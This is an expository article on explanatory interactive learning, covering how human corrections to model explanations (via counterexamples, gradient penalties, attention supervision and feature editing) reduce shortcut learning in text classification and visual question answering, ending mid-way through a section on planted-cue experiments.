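# Correcting a model's explanations: interactive learning from human feedback in language tasks and visual question answering

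## What it means to correct a model's explanation

In explanatory interactive learning, people help train a machine learning model. The system shows a person a prediction and an explanation of how the model reached it. The person corrects either or both, and the system updates the model. Ordinary supervised training uses only labels, which give the right answer for each example. Researchers began asking for more than labels because a model can give right answers for reasons unrelated to its task, and such a model tends to fail on data that differs from its training data.

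### A newsgroup classifier and a yellow banana

A common example uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. When they checked which words had influenced one of its predictions, they found "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the word was a good predictor of that class in the training data.

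Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on new material, 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. It was right 57.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained a second version after removing many of the words that do not carry over to other texts. It did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have kept the version that did worse on new material. Deleting the headers does not fix the dataset either, because the classifier then relies on the names of prolific posters. Even punctuation can give the class away, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, attribute to the writing styles of the people who posted in each group.

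The image case comes from visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, describe models that answer "yellow" when asked what colour a banana is, whatever the picture shows. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage this, because most bananas in the data are yellow and a model that ties the words of the question to "yellow" scores well without finding the fruit. *VQA* (2015), which introduced one of the most widely used datasets for the task, had already noted that this question can be answered without the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, measured similar patterns in the same dataset. "Tennis" is right for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", "2" is right for 39% of those that begin "How many", and answering "yes" without looking at the image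 scores 87% on questions that begin "Do you see a".

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, instead use the word for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The usual shortcut in VQA is a language prior, the tendency of certain answers to follow certain question wordings whatever the image shows.

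Whether a shortcut does visible harm depends on the test. The shortcut still works on an in-distribution test, where the data is drawn like the training data, but it can fail on an out-of-distribution test, where the patterns differ, as they did in the religious web pages for the newsgroup classifier. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) made two out-of-distribution tests for VQA by rearranging existing datasets so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. In one, the most frequent answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A widely used model called Stacked Attention Networks scored 25.0% on the other, VQA-CP v2, against 52.0% on the ordinary split of the same data. A model given only the questions fell from 43.0% to 16.0%.

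These scores are only indirect evidence of visual grounding, the degree to which a model's answer depends on the image regions relevant to the question. Without using human annotations of the relevant image regions, Cadene and colleagues raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 38.5% to 47.1% by giving less weight in training to examples that can be answered from the question alone.

### What the person sees

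Accuracy on held-out data does not reveal a shortcut, so a person needs some other view of the model to correct one. Most systems offer an attribution, an explanation that scores each part of an input, such as a word or an image region, by how much it influenced the model's output. For a text of *n* words, this is a list of *n* numbers, which an interface typically shows as highlighting. Attributions were the most common form of explanation in the studies of human correction that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a move in recent research from highlights towards explanations in free text and step-by-step reasoning.

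LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with the newsgroup example, treats the model as a black box. It makes many variants of an input by leaving out random sets of words, or by greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each variant. It then fits a simple linear model to the results by choosing weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

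where *f(z)* is the model's output for variant *z*, the vector *z′* records with ones and zeros which words the variant kept, and *π* gives more weight to variants close to the original input *x*. LIME permits only a few non-zero entries in *w*, and those entries are the scores the user sees. The fit describes the model's behaviour near that one input and nowhere else. Some reasons also escape it altogether: if a model calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no selection of patches can express that.

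An input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input value, $\partial \hat{y}/\partial x_d$. A large magnitude means that a small change to that pixel, or to the number standing for that word, would change the prediction a lot. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, preferred gradients to LIME because they are much faster to compute, fast enough to explain a whole dataset at every step of training. Gradients require a differentiable model, and they can become too small to be informative far from the boundary between two classes.

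Many neural networks use attention weights to form a weighted average of the words or image regions on the way to an answer. Anyone can read off these weights afterwards without extra computation. Researchers dispute whether the largest weight identifies the word or region the answer came from.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The dispute over attention depends on the difference between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its output, and plausible if it looks right to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to keep this distinction explicit. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would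 warn them of errors, but the highlights would not reflect how the model computed its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because someone who understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers instead use mechanical tests, such as erasing the words with the highest scores and checking whether the prediction changes. To test attention weights as explanations, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter showed in 2019 how to train a model that copies another model's predictions but has different attention weights. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail in some cases, since an explanation simplifies the model, so they propose judging how faithful an explanation is rather than whether it is faithful.

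Ross and colleagues found an unfaithful explanation when they trained a network on a small dataset that combined breast cancer data with measurements of iris flowers. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the four flower measurements from the test set, so the network had been using them. The gradients showed this dependence, but LIME reported only one important feature, which came from the cancer data. A user correcting LIME's explanation would not have seen any flower measurements to strike out.

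Faithfulness matters more when correcting explanations than when only inspecting them. Ross and colleagues base their method on the premise that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. If the explanations are not faithful, training may change which parts of the input are highlighted while the model keeps relying on the same shortcut. The person giving feedback cannot detect this failure, because a person can judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

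### The loop, and the case that labels cannot fix

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe the process as a three-step loop in which the system gives an explanation, a person gives feedback, and the system or its developers update the model. In the newsgroup example, LIME highlights words in a handful of posts, a crowd worker picks out "Posting" and other words that should not count, and the developers retrain the classifier without them. People can also give other feedback, such as a new weight for a word or a corrected label, and the update may change the model's parameters, its training data or the training procedure. Most systems explain one prediction at a time, which makes each explanation easy to read, but a person may have to look through many before finding a rare shortcut.

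The name "explanatory interactive learning" comes from Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, who distinguish three cases that the person can meet:

- The prediction and the explanation are both correct. The model is right for the right reasons, and the person does nothing.
- The prediction is wrong. The person supplies the correct label. Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation is then wrong as well and do not ask for a correction to it.
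- The prediction is correct and the explanation is wrong. The model is right for the wrong reasons, and the person marks the parts that the explanation presents as relevant and that are in fact irrelevant.

Labels cannot correct a model that is right for the wrong reasons, because its predictions already match them. Ross and colleagues built a toy dataset in which this is exactly the case. Its images are five pixels by five, in four possible colours. In every image of one class, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ from one another. In the other class, neither is true. A model can learn either the corner rule or the top-row rule and fit every label perfectly, and adding more labelled images of the same kind would not change this. When Ross and colleagues trained a network on labels alone, it learned the corner rule every time. An annotation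 marking the corners as irrelevant provides information that the labels lack.

Labels do help when someone can find examples on which the two rules disagree, such as a green banana with the label "green" for the banana question. Collecting such examples is therefore an alternative to correcting explanations, but it has limits. Goyal and colleagues tried it on a large scale by showing crowd workers a question with 24 images similar to the original and asking them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The workers found no such image for 22% of the questions, and a banana that is not yellow was typical of what they could not find. The resulting balanced dataset, VQA v2, weakened the language priors but did not remove them. Cadene and colleagues report that a model that sees only the questions still answers about 44% of them correctly.

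A correction in Teso and Kersting's scheme is also limited because it specifies what the model should ignore but not what it should use instead. A classifier that can no longer rely on headers may start relying on posters' names, and the person then has to catch that too.

### How the idea developed

This loop combines two older lines of research. In 2007 Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko improved text classifiers using rationales, the words or passages a person marks as the reason for a label. From 2009 Simone Stumpf, Todd Kulesza and colleagues approached the problem through user interfaces, in work called explanatory debugging. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, consider explanatory debugging the first framework to build explanations into interactive learning. Its best-known system, EluciDebug, sorted email and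 showed which words made the classifier file a message under work or personal. The user could raise or lower the importance of each word.

EluciDebug used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that weighs the evidence of each word separately. The displayed importance of a word corresponded to a model parameter, so the explanation closely reflected the model and corrections took effect immediately. Neural networks have no such controls. In 2016, LIME made it possible to explain any classifier's predictions, but it did not provide a general way to train a model on corrections. Ross and colleagues introduced one for neural networks in 2017, which penalizes input gradients wherever an annotator has marked the input as irrelevant. In 2018, Teso and Kersting combined explanation and correction in a single loop with CAIPI, an algorithm that turns each correction into extra training examples.

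In 2021 the field was still small. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni searched for studies in which people fixed language-processing models by responding to explanations. They checked 234 papers from their keyword search by hand and ended up with 15 studies. Thirteen of these at least partly involved classifying single texts, and all 15 used only English data. Only two worked with pretrained language models (BERT and its relative RoBERTa), although such models already dominated language processing. Four used simulated users, programs that supply corrections from a known answer key, instead of human participants.

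One of the 15 studies in the survey concerned VQA. Its participants judged rules about the model's weaknesses instead of marking image regions, so the survey contains no case of a person correcting a VQA model's attribution over an image.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also relay a criticism that the faults in the experiments they reviewed were often too easy. Five of the studies used 20 Newsgroups, where a developer could remove some of the worst shortcuts by deleting punctuation before training. The criticism is fair, but a developer has to know about a shortcut before deleting it, and Ribeiro and colleagues discovered the problem with the headers through an explanation. A more serious problem is that most studies measured a model before and after feedback, or compared versions of a single system, so they provide little evidence about which kind of explanation or feedback works best.

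### Live correction and stored annotation

The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues uses a table of ones and zeros to mark which parts of each training example are irrelevant. The penalty is computed the same way whether a person filled in the table after seeing the model's explanations or before the model existed. Experiments that test quite different things can therefore use the same training method.

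Suppose the task is again to classify newsgroup posts. In live correction, a participant sees a post in which the system has highlighted "Host" and strikes the word out. With stored annotation, people read the posts and underline the passages they think identify the topic. Researchers later train a model so that its attributions fall on those passages, and the annotators never see what the model was using. With a simulated user, a program imitates live correction by striking out highlighted words that are not on a list of relevant words. Teso and Kersting made such a list for 20 Newsgroups by automatic feature selection, which kept about a fifth of the words.

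Teso, Stammer and colleagues see two advantages in live correction. Most datasets do not record which words or pixels are relevant, and a participant provides this information on the spot. The participant also needs to respond only to faults the model shows, which takes far less work than annotating everything. But live correction works only if the explanation shows the fault and people notice it. Stored annotation avoids both difficulties, so a gain from it is evidence that a model can learn from human annotations, but not yet that people will find the faults in a model's explanations when they look at them.

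Much of the research described as using human feedback on explanations relies on previously collected annotations, especially in VQA. There, the annotations are usually human attention maps, which record the image regions a person needed to see to answer a question. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey covers only feedback that people give in response to an explanation, so it excludes training on these maps. The quickest way to classify an experiment is to check whether the annotators saw the model's explanation before they made their annotations.

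## Ways of turning a correction into a change in the model

After a user strikes out a highlighted word, the system still needs a way to update the classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni group the 15 studies in their survey by what the update altered. Eleven changed the training data, four influenced the training process and four adjusted the model's parameters, with four studies counted in two groups each. All four that adjusted parameters used naive Bayes, whose parameters are simple enough for a person to read.

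Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide methods for neural networks more finely. Some add corrected examples to the data. Others leave the data alone and add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}$$

Here *L*<sub>pred</sub> measures how far the predictions are from the labels, *L*<sub>exp</sub> measures how far the explanations are from what the person asked for, and *λ* sets the weight of *L*<sub>exp</sub>. *L*<sub>exp</sub> can penalise attribution on parts the person marked as irrelevant, or reward attribution on parts marked as relevant.

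### Changing the training data

The crudest way to apply a correction is to delete the word from every training text and retrain the model, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin did with words that crowd workers rejected. This works for "Posting" but less well for "Host", which is relevant to the topic in a post about communion.

CAIPI applies each correction to a single example instead. It builds on active learning, in which a program chooses the unlabelled examples that a person should label next. It starts with a small labelled set *L*, a large unlabelled pool *U* and a limit *T* on the number of rounds. Teso and Kersting, in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, give these steps:

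1. Fit a classifier *f* to *L*.
2. Choose an input *x* from *U*.
3. Compute the prediction *ŷ* = *f*(*x*).
4. Compute an explanation of that prediction, here with LIME.
5. Show the person the input, the prediction and the explanation.
6. Collect the correct label and a correction *C*, the set of parts that the explanation scores as relevant and the person considers irrelevant.
7. Convert *C* into counterexamples.
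8. Add *x* with its label, and the counterexamples, to *L*. Remove *x* from *U*.
9. Fit *f* again to the larger *L*. Return to step 2 unless the rounds have run out or *f* is good enough.

CAIPI adds steps 4 and 7 to ordinary active learning. For each part in *C*, step 7 makes *c* copies of the input with the same label and changes only that part. It can fill the part with random values, switch it to another value, or copy the value from another training example of the same class. The last option doesn't help against a shortcut that looks the same throughout a class, because the copied value contains the same cue.

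LIME samples at random, so it can explain the same prediction differently on two runs. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times per query and kept the parts it selected most often. Early in training, the explanations may be arbitrarily bad and can mislead the person, so Teso and Kersting also suggest hiding them for the first few rounds.

Step 2 can miss the cases most worth correcting. In the newsgroup experiment, CAIPI picked the posts about which the classifier was least certain. But a classifier that relies on a shortcut may be very confident wherever the shortcut appears, in which case this rule passes over those posts. Teso and Kersting proposed choosing queries by how informative their explanations are, but left that to future work.

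The method works with any classifier that the developers can run and retrain, and with any explanation method that identifies parts a program can alter. However, someone has to decide what a sensible alteration is. Replacing a snowy background with random pixels, for example, produces a picture unlike any photograph. The training set also grows quickly. A person who strikes out six words when *c* is 5 adds 30 examples, and adding five copies of every image to a set of 60,000 makes it six times as large. Friedrich and colleagues point out that partial marks are a further problem, because if the person marks half of a cue, the copies still contain the other half and the originals still contain all of it.

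Why should altered copies make a model ignore something? Teso and Kersting answer for a linear classifier with two features, of which only the first is relevant:

$$f(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + w_2\phi_2(x) + b$$

The ideal correction would force *w*<sub>2</sub> to zero. In geometric terms, the weight vector would be orthogonal, or at right angles, to the direction (0, 1) along which only the irrelevant feature varies. A max-margin classifier, such as a support vector machine, looks for the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Each counterexample adds one more such requirement. Now take two counterexamples made from the same input that both score exactly 1. Their scores are equal, so subtracting one from the other gives

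$$w \cdot \bigl(\phi(\bar{x}_1) - \phi(\bar{x}_2)\bigr) = 0$$

The two copies differ only in the irrelevant feature, so their difference is (0, *d*) for some non-zero *d*. The equation then reduces to *w*<sub>2</sub>*d* = 0, so *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0.

The argument depends on both copies lying exactly on the margin. Copies that score more than 1 do not constrain the solution, and two copies with different values of the irrelevant feature are not guaranteed to lie on the margin. Teso and Kersting therefore claim only that counterexamples encourage orthogonality. In one of their tests, the counterexamples had little effect on a standard support vector machine, but they did affect a version that favours weights of exactly zero.

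A more restricted kind of feedback has firmer guarantees. In Discriminative Feature Feedback, a protocol that Dasgupta and colleagues defined in 2018, the teacher names a feature that separates the current input from an earlier one. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) reviews algorithms for this protocol with proven limits on the number of mistakes, including one whose limit depends on how often the teacher breaks the protocol's rules. The proofs apply to learners designed for the protocol, not to a neural network retrained on counterexamples.

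### Penalising the explanation

Ross and colleagues leave the training data as they are and write the person's marks into the loss:

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which trains the model to give right answers. Here *y<sub>nk</sub>* is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* is the probability the model gives to that class. The third term is also standard and keeps the parameters *θ* small.

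The middle term encourages right reasons. *A<sub>nd</sub>* is 1 if the person marked part *d* of example *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked parts add nothing. For a marked part, the derivative measures how much a small change in that part would move the sum of the log-probabilities of all the classes. Squaring it makes a push towards either class count equally. If nobody has marked anything, the term is zero and training proceeds as usual. If everything is marked, the term penalizes sensitivity to all the inputs, a general technique that Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced in 1992.

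A loss could instead encourage large gradients on the relevant parts. Ross and colleagues decided against this because the gradient on even a decisive word should be small when the example is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They also chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked parts, because people's marks may be imprecise. With a penalty, the model can keep using a marked part if the labels support it strongly enough. Because each example has its own row in *A*, an annotator can mark "Host" in one post and leave it unmarked in another.

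Developers normally choose a setting like *λ*<sub>1</sub> by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. Here those data contain the same shortcut, so this method would favour a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*<sub>1</sub> until the first two terms are roughly equal. In their test, an error of a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger value reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

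The method needs access to the model's internals, and it has to recompute the explanations throughout training, which is practical only because gradients are fast to compute. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds to explain one image of a handwritten digit with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with gradients. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 images takes about 26 hours with LIME and less than three seconds with gradients, and training passes over the data many times.

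Marking individual inputs can be awkward when they mean nothing to a person, as with single pixels or the numbers that represent a word. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) moved the penalty to the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each position corresponds to a coarse region of the image. The matching explanation method, Grad-CAM, draws a heat map from the gradients at that layer. The paper's version of the loop can either convert the correction into counterexamples or store it as a mask for the penalty. Teso and colleagues say the penalty version trains faster and needs no extra storage. Other variants replace the gradient with a more elaborate measure of influence. Friedrich and colleagues found that one variant, which uses second derivatives, was slow, and they had to cap the loss to keep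 training stable.

Ross and colleagues also devised a procedure for when nobody can say in advance which parts are irrelevant. They train a model, find the inputs on which its gradients are largest, mark all of those as irrelevant and train another model. Repeating this yields a series of models that rely on different evidence. The expert then chooses among the finished models, so they need to recognise a good explanation but don't have to draw a mask.

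### A two-word example

A very small classifier shows how the two approaches differ. It looks for two words in a text and adds up their weights, 1 for a relevant word and 2 for an irrelevant one. With *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> equal to 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, the probability of the positive class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}}$$

A positive text contains both words. The total is 3, so *p* is about 0.95 and the loss on the label, −log *p*, is about 0.05. The prediction is right, but mostly for the wrong reason, so the person strikes out the second word.

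The counterexample is the same text without the irrelevant word. Its total is 1, so *p* drops to 0.73 and the loss rises to 0.31, about six times the loss on the original. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is −(1 − *p*) times the input, which gives −0.27 for the relevant word and 0 for the irrelevant one, because that word is absent. A training step on the counterexample therefore raises the relevant weight and leaves the irrelevant weight at 2. Training on the original text still raises both weights slightly.

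The irrelevant word's weight falls only if something else lowers it, such as a penalty on large weights. Suppose the loss includes 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights. Trained to completion on the original text alone, the classifier gives both words a weight of 1.06. Adding the counterexample changes the weights to 1.94 for the relevant word and 0.68 for the irrelevant one, which therefore still affects the score. In the max-margin classifier in Teso and Kersting's argument, the irrelevant weight can fall to zero, because raising a score above 1 brings no further benefit. With no constant term, the smallest relevant and irrelevant weights that give every example a score of at least 1 are (0.5, 0.5) for the original alone and (1, 0) with the counterexample added.

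Counterexamples work more directly when the altered part can indicate another class. If a grey patch in the corner of each image reveals which digit the image shows, a copy of a 7 with the patch for 3, still labelled 7, produces a large loss for any model that relies on the patch. The quickest way to reduce that loss is to give the patch less weight. Deleting a word doesn't add evidence for another class in this way.

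The gradient penalty acts on the irrelevant weight itself. With two classes, the derivative inside the middle term of the loss is *w*<sub>2</sub>(1 − 2*p*), so the penalty before scaling by *λ*<sub>1</sub> is

$$\bigl(w_2(1-2p)\bigr)^2 = \bigl(2 \times (1 - 1.905)\bigr)^2 \approx 3.3$$

Reducing *w*<sub>2</sub> to zero removes it, which is the intended effect. The factor (1 − 2*p*) allows another way out, because it shrinks as *p* approaches 0.5:

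| Relevant weight | Irrelevant weight | Predicted probability | Penalty before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.3 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

In the second row, the model has stopped using the relevant word, and the penalty is lower than before. In the third, the model is completely unsure, and the penalty is zero even though the irrelevant weight has not changed. The label loss discourages these ways of lowering the penalty, so the balance between the two terms matters. At *λ*<sub>1</sub> = 1, the first training step lowers both weights. At about 0.015, where the two terms are equal, as Ross and colleagues recommend, the first step raises the relevant weight and lowers the irrelevant one.

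The choice of gradient to penalise also matters. Ross and colleagues tried using the log-probability of the predicted class alone and found the results comparable but slightly less stable. In the two-word classifier, that version gives a penalty of only 0.009. The gradient of log *p* shrinks as the model grows more confident, so the penalty would be weakest where the shortcut has made the model most certain.

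### Pulling attributions towards human ones

Instead of marking what the model should ignore, people can mark what it should use. The best-known method of this kind is HINT, which trains a model to rank image regions by importance as people did. Friedrich and colleagues use a simpler version for their comparison, the squared distance between the model's attributions and a human mask:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \bigl(\text{expl}(x_n) - M_n\bigr)^2$$

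In this formula, ones in *M* mark relevant parts, whereas ones in *A* mark irrelevant parts. Wherever *M* is zero, the loss pushes attribution down, so it also trains the model to ignore any relevant word the annotator overlooked. A penalty on wrong reasons does not require treating unmarked parts as irrelevant.

The two kinds of loss suit different sources of feedback. A person looking at a model's explanation can easily say that a corner patch or a header is irrelevant. Saying what the model should have used is harder, and Friedrich and colleagues note that the relevant part of an image is usually much smaller than the irrelevant part. Stored annotations such as human attention maps usually record what people found relevant, so the natural choice for them is a loss that pulls the model's explanation towards the human marks.

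Neither loss can replace the other. A model that avoids one wrong reason may adopt another, and a model that gives more attribution to the right region may still use a shortcut outside it. Friedrich and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of mark and weighting each by how sure the person is.

Attention weights offer a cheaper target. Developers can compare the weight *α<sub>i</sub>* on each word or region directly with a human mark *m<sub>i</sub>*, once they have scaled the marks to add up to 1. One simple loss is

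$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\sum_i (\alpha_i - m_i)^2$$

Guiding a model's attention towards the words people mark avoids the extra differentiation that a gradient penalty needs. Because attention weights normally add up to 1, more weight on the marked words also means less on the rest. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) cites a method that uses human explanations to guide attention in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The approach is rare in live correction. Only one of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed took feedback on attention, and it concerned questions about tables.

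Correcting the attention weights may not correct the prediction, because the network multiplies each weight by a value computed from the word, and training can change that value too. Suppose a network gives the two words from the example equal attention, 0.5 each, and values of 2 and 4. Their contributions are 1 and 2, as before. Training on human marks then moves the attention to 0.9 and 0.1. If the values change to 1.11 and 20, the contributions are still about 1 and 2, and the prediction for that text stays the same. The highlighting now looks right, but the irrelevant word still counts for twice as much as the relevant one. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that networks with different attention weights can make the same predictions, so this freedom exists in practice. Whether training uses it depends on the model and the data, so a test of attention supervision should also check the model's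 predictions when the irrelevant words are absent.

### Editing what the model has learned

In a transparent model, the person can skip these steps and change a parameter directly. In the two-word classifier, setting the second weight to zero would immediately lower the probability for the original text from 0.95 to 0.73.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, worked out how to do this in naive Bayes for EluciDebug. The classifier multiplies the overall probability of a class by the probability of each word in that class. It estimates the latter by counting:

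$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

*F<sub>nc</sub>* is the number of times word *n* occurs in the labelled messages of class *c*. The smoothing term *p<sub>nc</sub>* is normally 1, so that a word that never occurs in those messages doesn't get a probability of zero. It acts as a number of imaginary occurrences of the word, which EluciDebug lets users change.

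Suppose the model uses ten words, each with *p* set to 1, and the messages about hockey contain 100 occurrences of them, four of which are "canadian". The probability of "canadian" is then (1 + 4) / (10 + 100), or 0.045. If a user considers the word strong evidence of hockey and drags its bar upwards, its *p* might rise from 1 to 11 and its probability to 15 / 120, or 0.125.

This edit would have less effect as the user labelled more messages. With ten times as many occurrences of every word, the same 11 imaginary ones would give a probability of (11 + 40) / (20 + 1,000), or 0.05. Kulesza and colleagues therefore recalculate the smoothing terms whenever the counts change, keeping their ratio to the real counts fixed. In the example, *p* grows to 110 and the probability stays at 0.125. They did this because people who see a system disregard their feedback tend to stop giving it. Ross and colleagues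 instead let strong evidence in the labels override a mark. Permanent edits suit a user who knows what they want from their own email folders, but a soft penalty is safer when the marks come from hurried annotators.

A neural network has no parameter for "canadian", but it may have an internal feature that responds to a recognisable group of phrases. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let people switch such features off. They treat a text classifier as two parts. The first turns a text into a list of features **f**, and the second computes class probabilities from that list using a weight matrix **W**. The procedure has four steps:

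1. For every training text, compute how much each word contributed to each feature.
2. Draw a word cloud for each feature from the phrases that activate it most.
3. Ask people which class, if any, each cloud suggests, and compare their answers with the class that the feature supports in **W**.
4. Disable the features that do not match, freeze the first part of the network and retrain the second on the original data.

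The disabling uses a mask **Q**, which has the same shape as **W** and starts out full of ones:

$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\bigl((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\bigr)$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two matrices, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Setting a column of **Q** to zeros disconnects one feature from every class, and retraining cannot restore the connection.

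The networks in the FIND experiments had only 30 features, so people could judge a whole model by looking at 30 word clouds. Switching off a feature is a coarse correction, because one feature can respond to several unrelated phrases and the useful ones are lost along with the rest. The shortcut may also survive in a feature that looked harmless, and using it still helps the model fit the retraining data.

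Sometimes nobody can retrain the model or access its internals. Teso and colleagues describe a system by Elizabeth Daly and colleagues that shows people approximate rules for the model's behaviour and lets them edit the conditions, for example by changing an age limit from 26 to 30. The system stores the edit outside the model and applies it to new inputs. Results get worse once the edited rules differ too much from the underlying model's behaviour.

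### What the methods can express

Most of these methods limit corrections to the terms the explanation uses. Teso and colleagues give the example of an attribution that highlights a red sports car. The model might be relying on the presence of a car, on its being a sports car or on its being red, and marking those pixels doesn't show which of these is the mistake. Editing a rule or switching off a feature can be more specific if the model has a rule or feature for what needs correcting.

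| Method | Access to the model | Main cost | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Run it and retrain it | More training data, and a sensible way to alter each part | "The answer stays the same if this part changes" | What to use instead; faults in parts nobody can alter sensibly |
| Penalty on marked parts | Gradients and the training procedure | Explanations recomputed throughout training; tuning of *λ*<sub>1</sub> | "Rely less on this part of this example" | What to use instead; a guaranteed ban |
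| Attraction to human attributions | Gradients and the training procedure | Careful marking of everything relevant | "Rely on this part" | With a reward alone, a ban on shortcuts elsewhere |
| Attention supervision | Attention weights and the training procedure | Marks on words or regions; little extra computation | "Give this part more weight in the average" | What the model should compute from that part |
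| Parameter editing | Readable parameters | Restriction to simple models | "Count this word more, less or not at all" | Relevance that depends on context |
| Switching off features | Internal features and the final layer | A word cloud and a human judgement for each feature | "Never use this learned pattern" | A distinction within one feature; a pattern the model has not learned |

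## Controlled experiments with planted cues and simulated users

To test whether these methods work, researchers need data in which they know what the model should ignore. The simplest way to get it is to plant a cue. They add a small grey square to every training image and make its shade depend on the class, so a network can predict the class from the square without learning what a shoe or a shirt looks like. In the test images the shade is random, so a network that relies on it fails. A simulated user has a record of each square's position and marks exactly those pixels as ones the model should ignore.

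The design gives three test accuracies to compare. *A*<sub>clean</sub> comes from a network trained without squares, *A*<sub>fooled</sub> from one trained with squares and labels alone, and *A*<sub>corrected</sub> from one trained with squares and corrections. The share of the damage that the corrections undo is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{corrected}} - A_{\text{fooled}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{fooled}}}$$

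Nearly all of these experiments use images, because an experimenter can specify exactly which pixels contain the cue. With text, people may disagree about whether a word is a proper reason for a label. Schramowski and colleagues found right and wrong reasons harder to define for language and demonstrated their method on images only.

### Grey squares on pictures of clothes

Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI's counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. They added a four-by-four-pixel patch to a random corner of each picture. A simple neural network trained on the labels alone correctly classified 97% of the training images and 48% of the test images. Adding one counterexample per training image, with the patch filled at random, raised test accuracy to 82%. Three or five per image raised it to 85%, and so did the gradient penalty.

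The test favored the counterexamples. The experimenters filled the patch at random in both the counterexamples and the test images, so with five copies added for each picture, five sixths of the training set looked like the test set. But the gradient penalty reached the same accuracy without such copies, so the recovery does not depend on this advantage. A more important limit is that the corrections covered every training image from the start, and no step of the experiment depended on an explanation revealing the patch.

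Teso and Kersting ran the full loop on the small colour images in which a corner rule and a top-row rule both fit every label. The classifier's input recorded, for each pair of pixels, whether the two had the same colour. The simulated user favoured one rule at a time and struck out any highlighted pixel that this rule did not need. To see what the classifier had learned, Teso and Kersting wrote its weights as a mixture of the ideal weights for the two rules:

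$$w = \alpha_0 w_0^* + \alpha_1 w_1^* + \text{residual}$$

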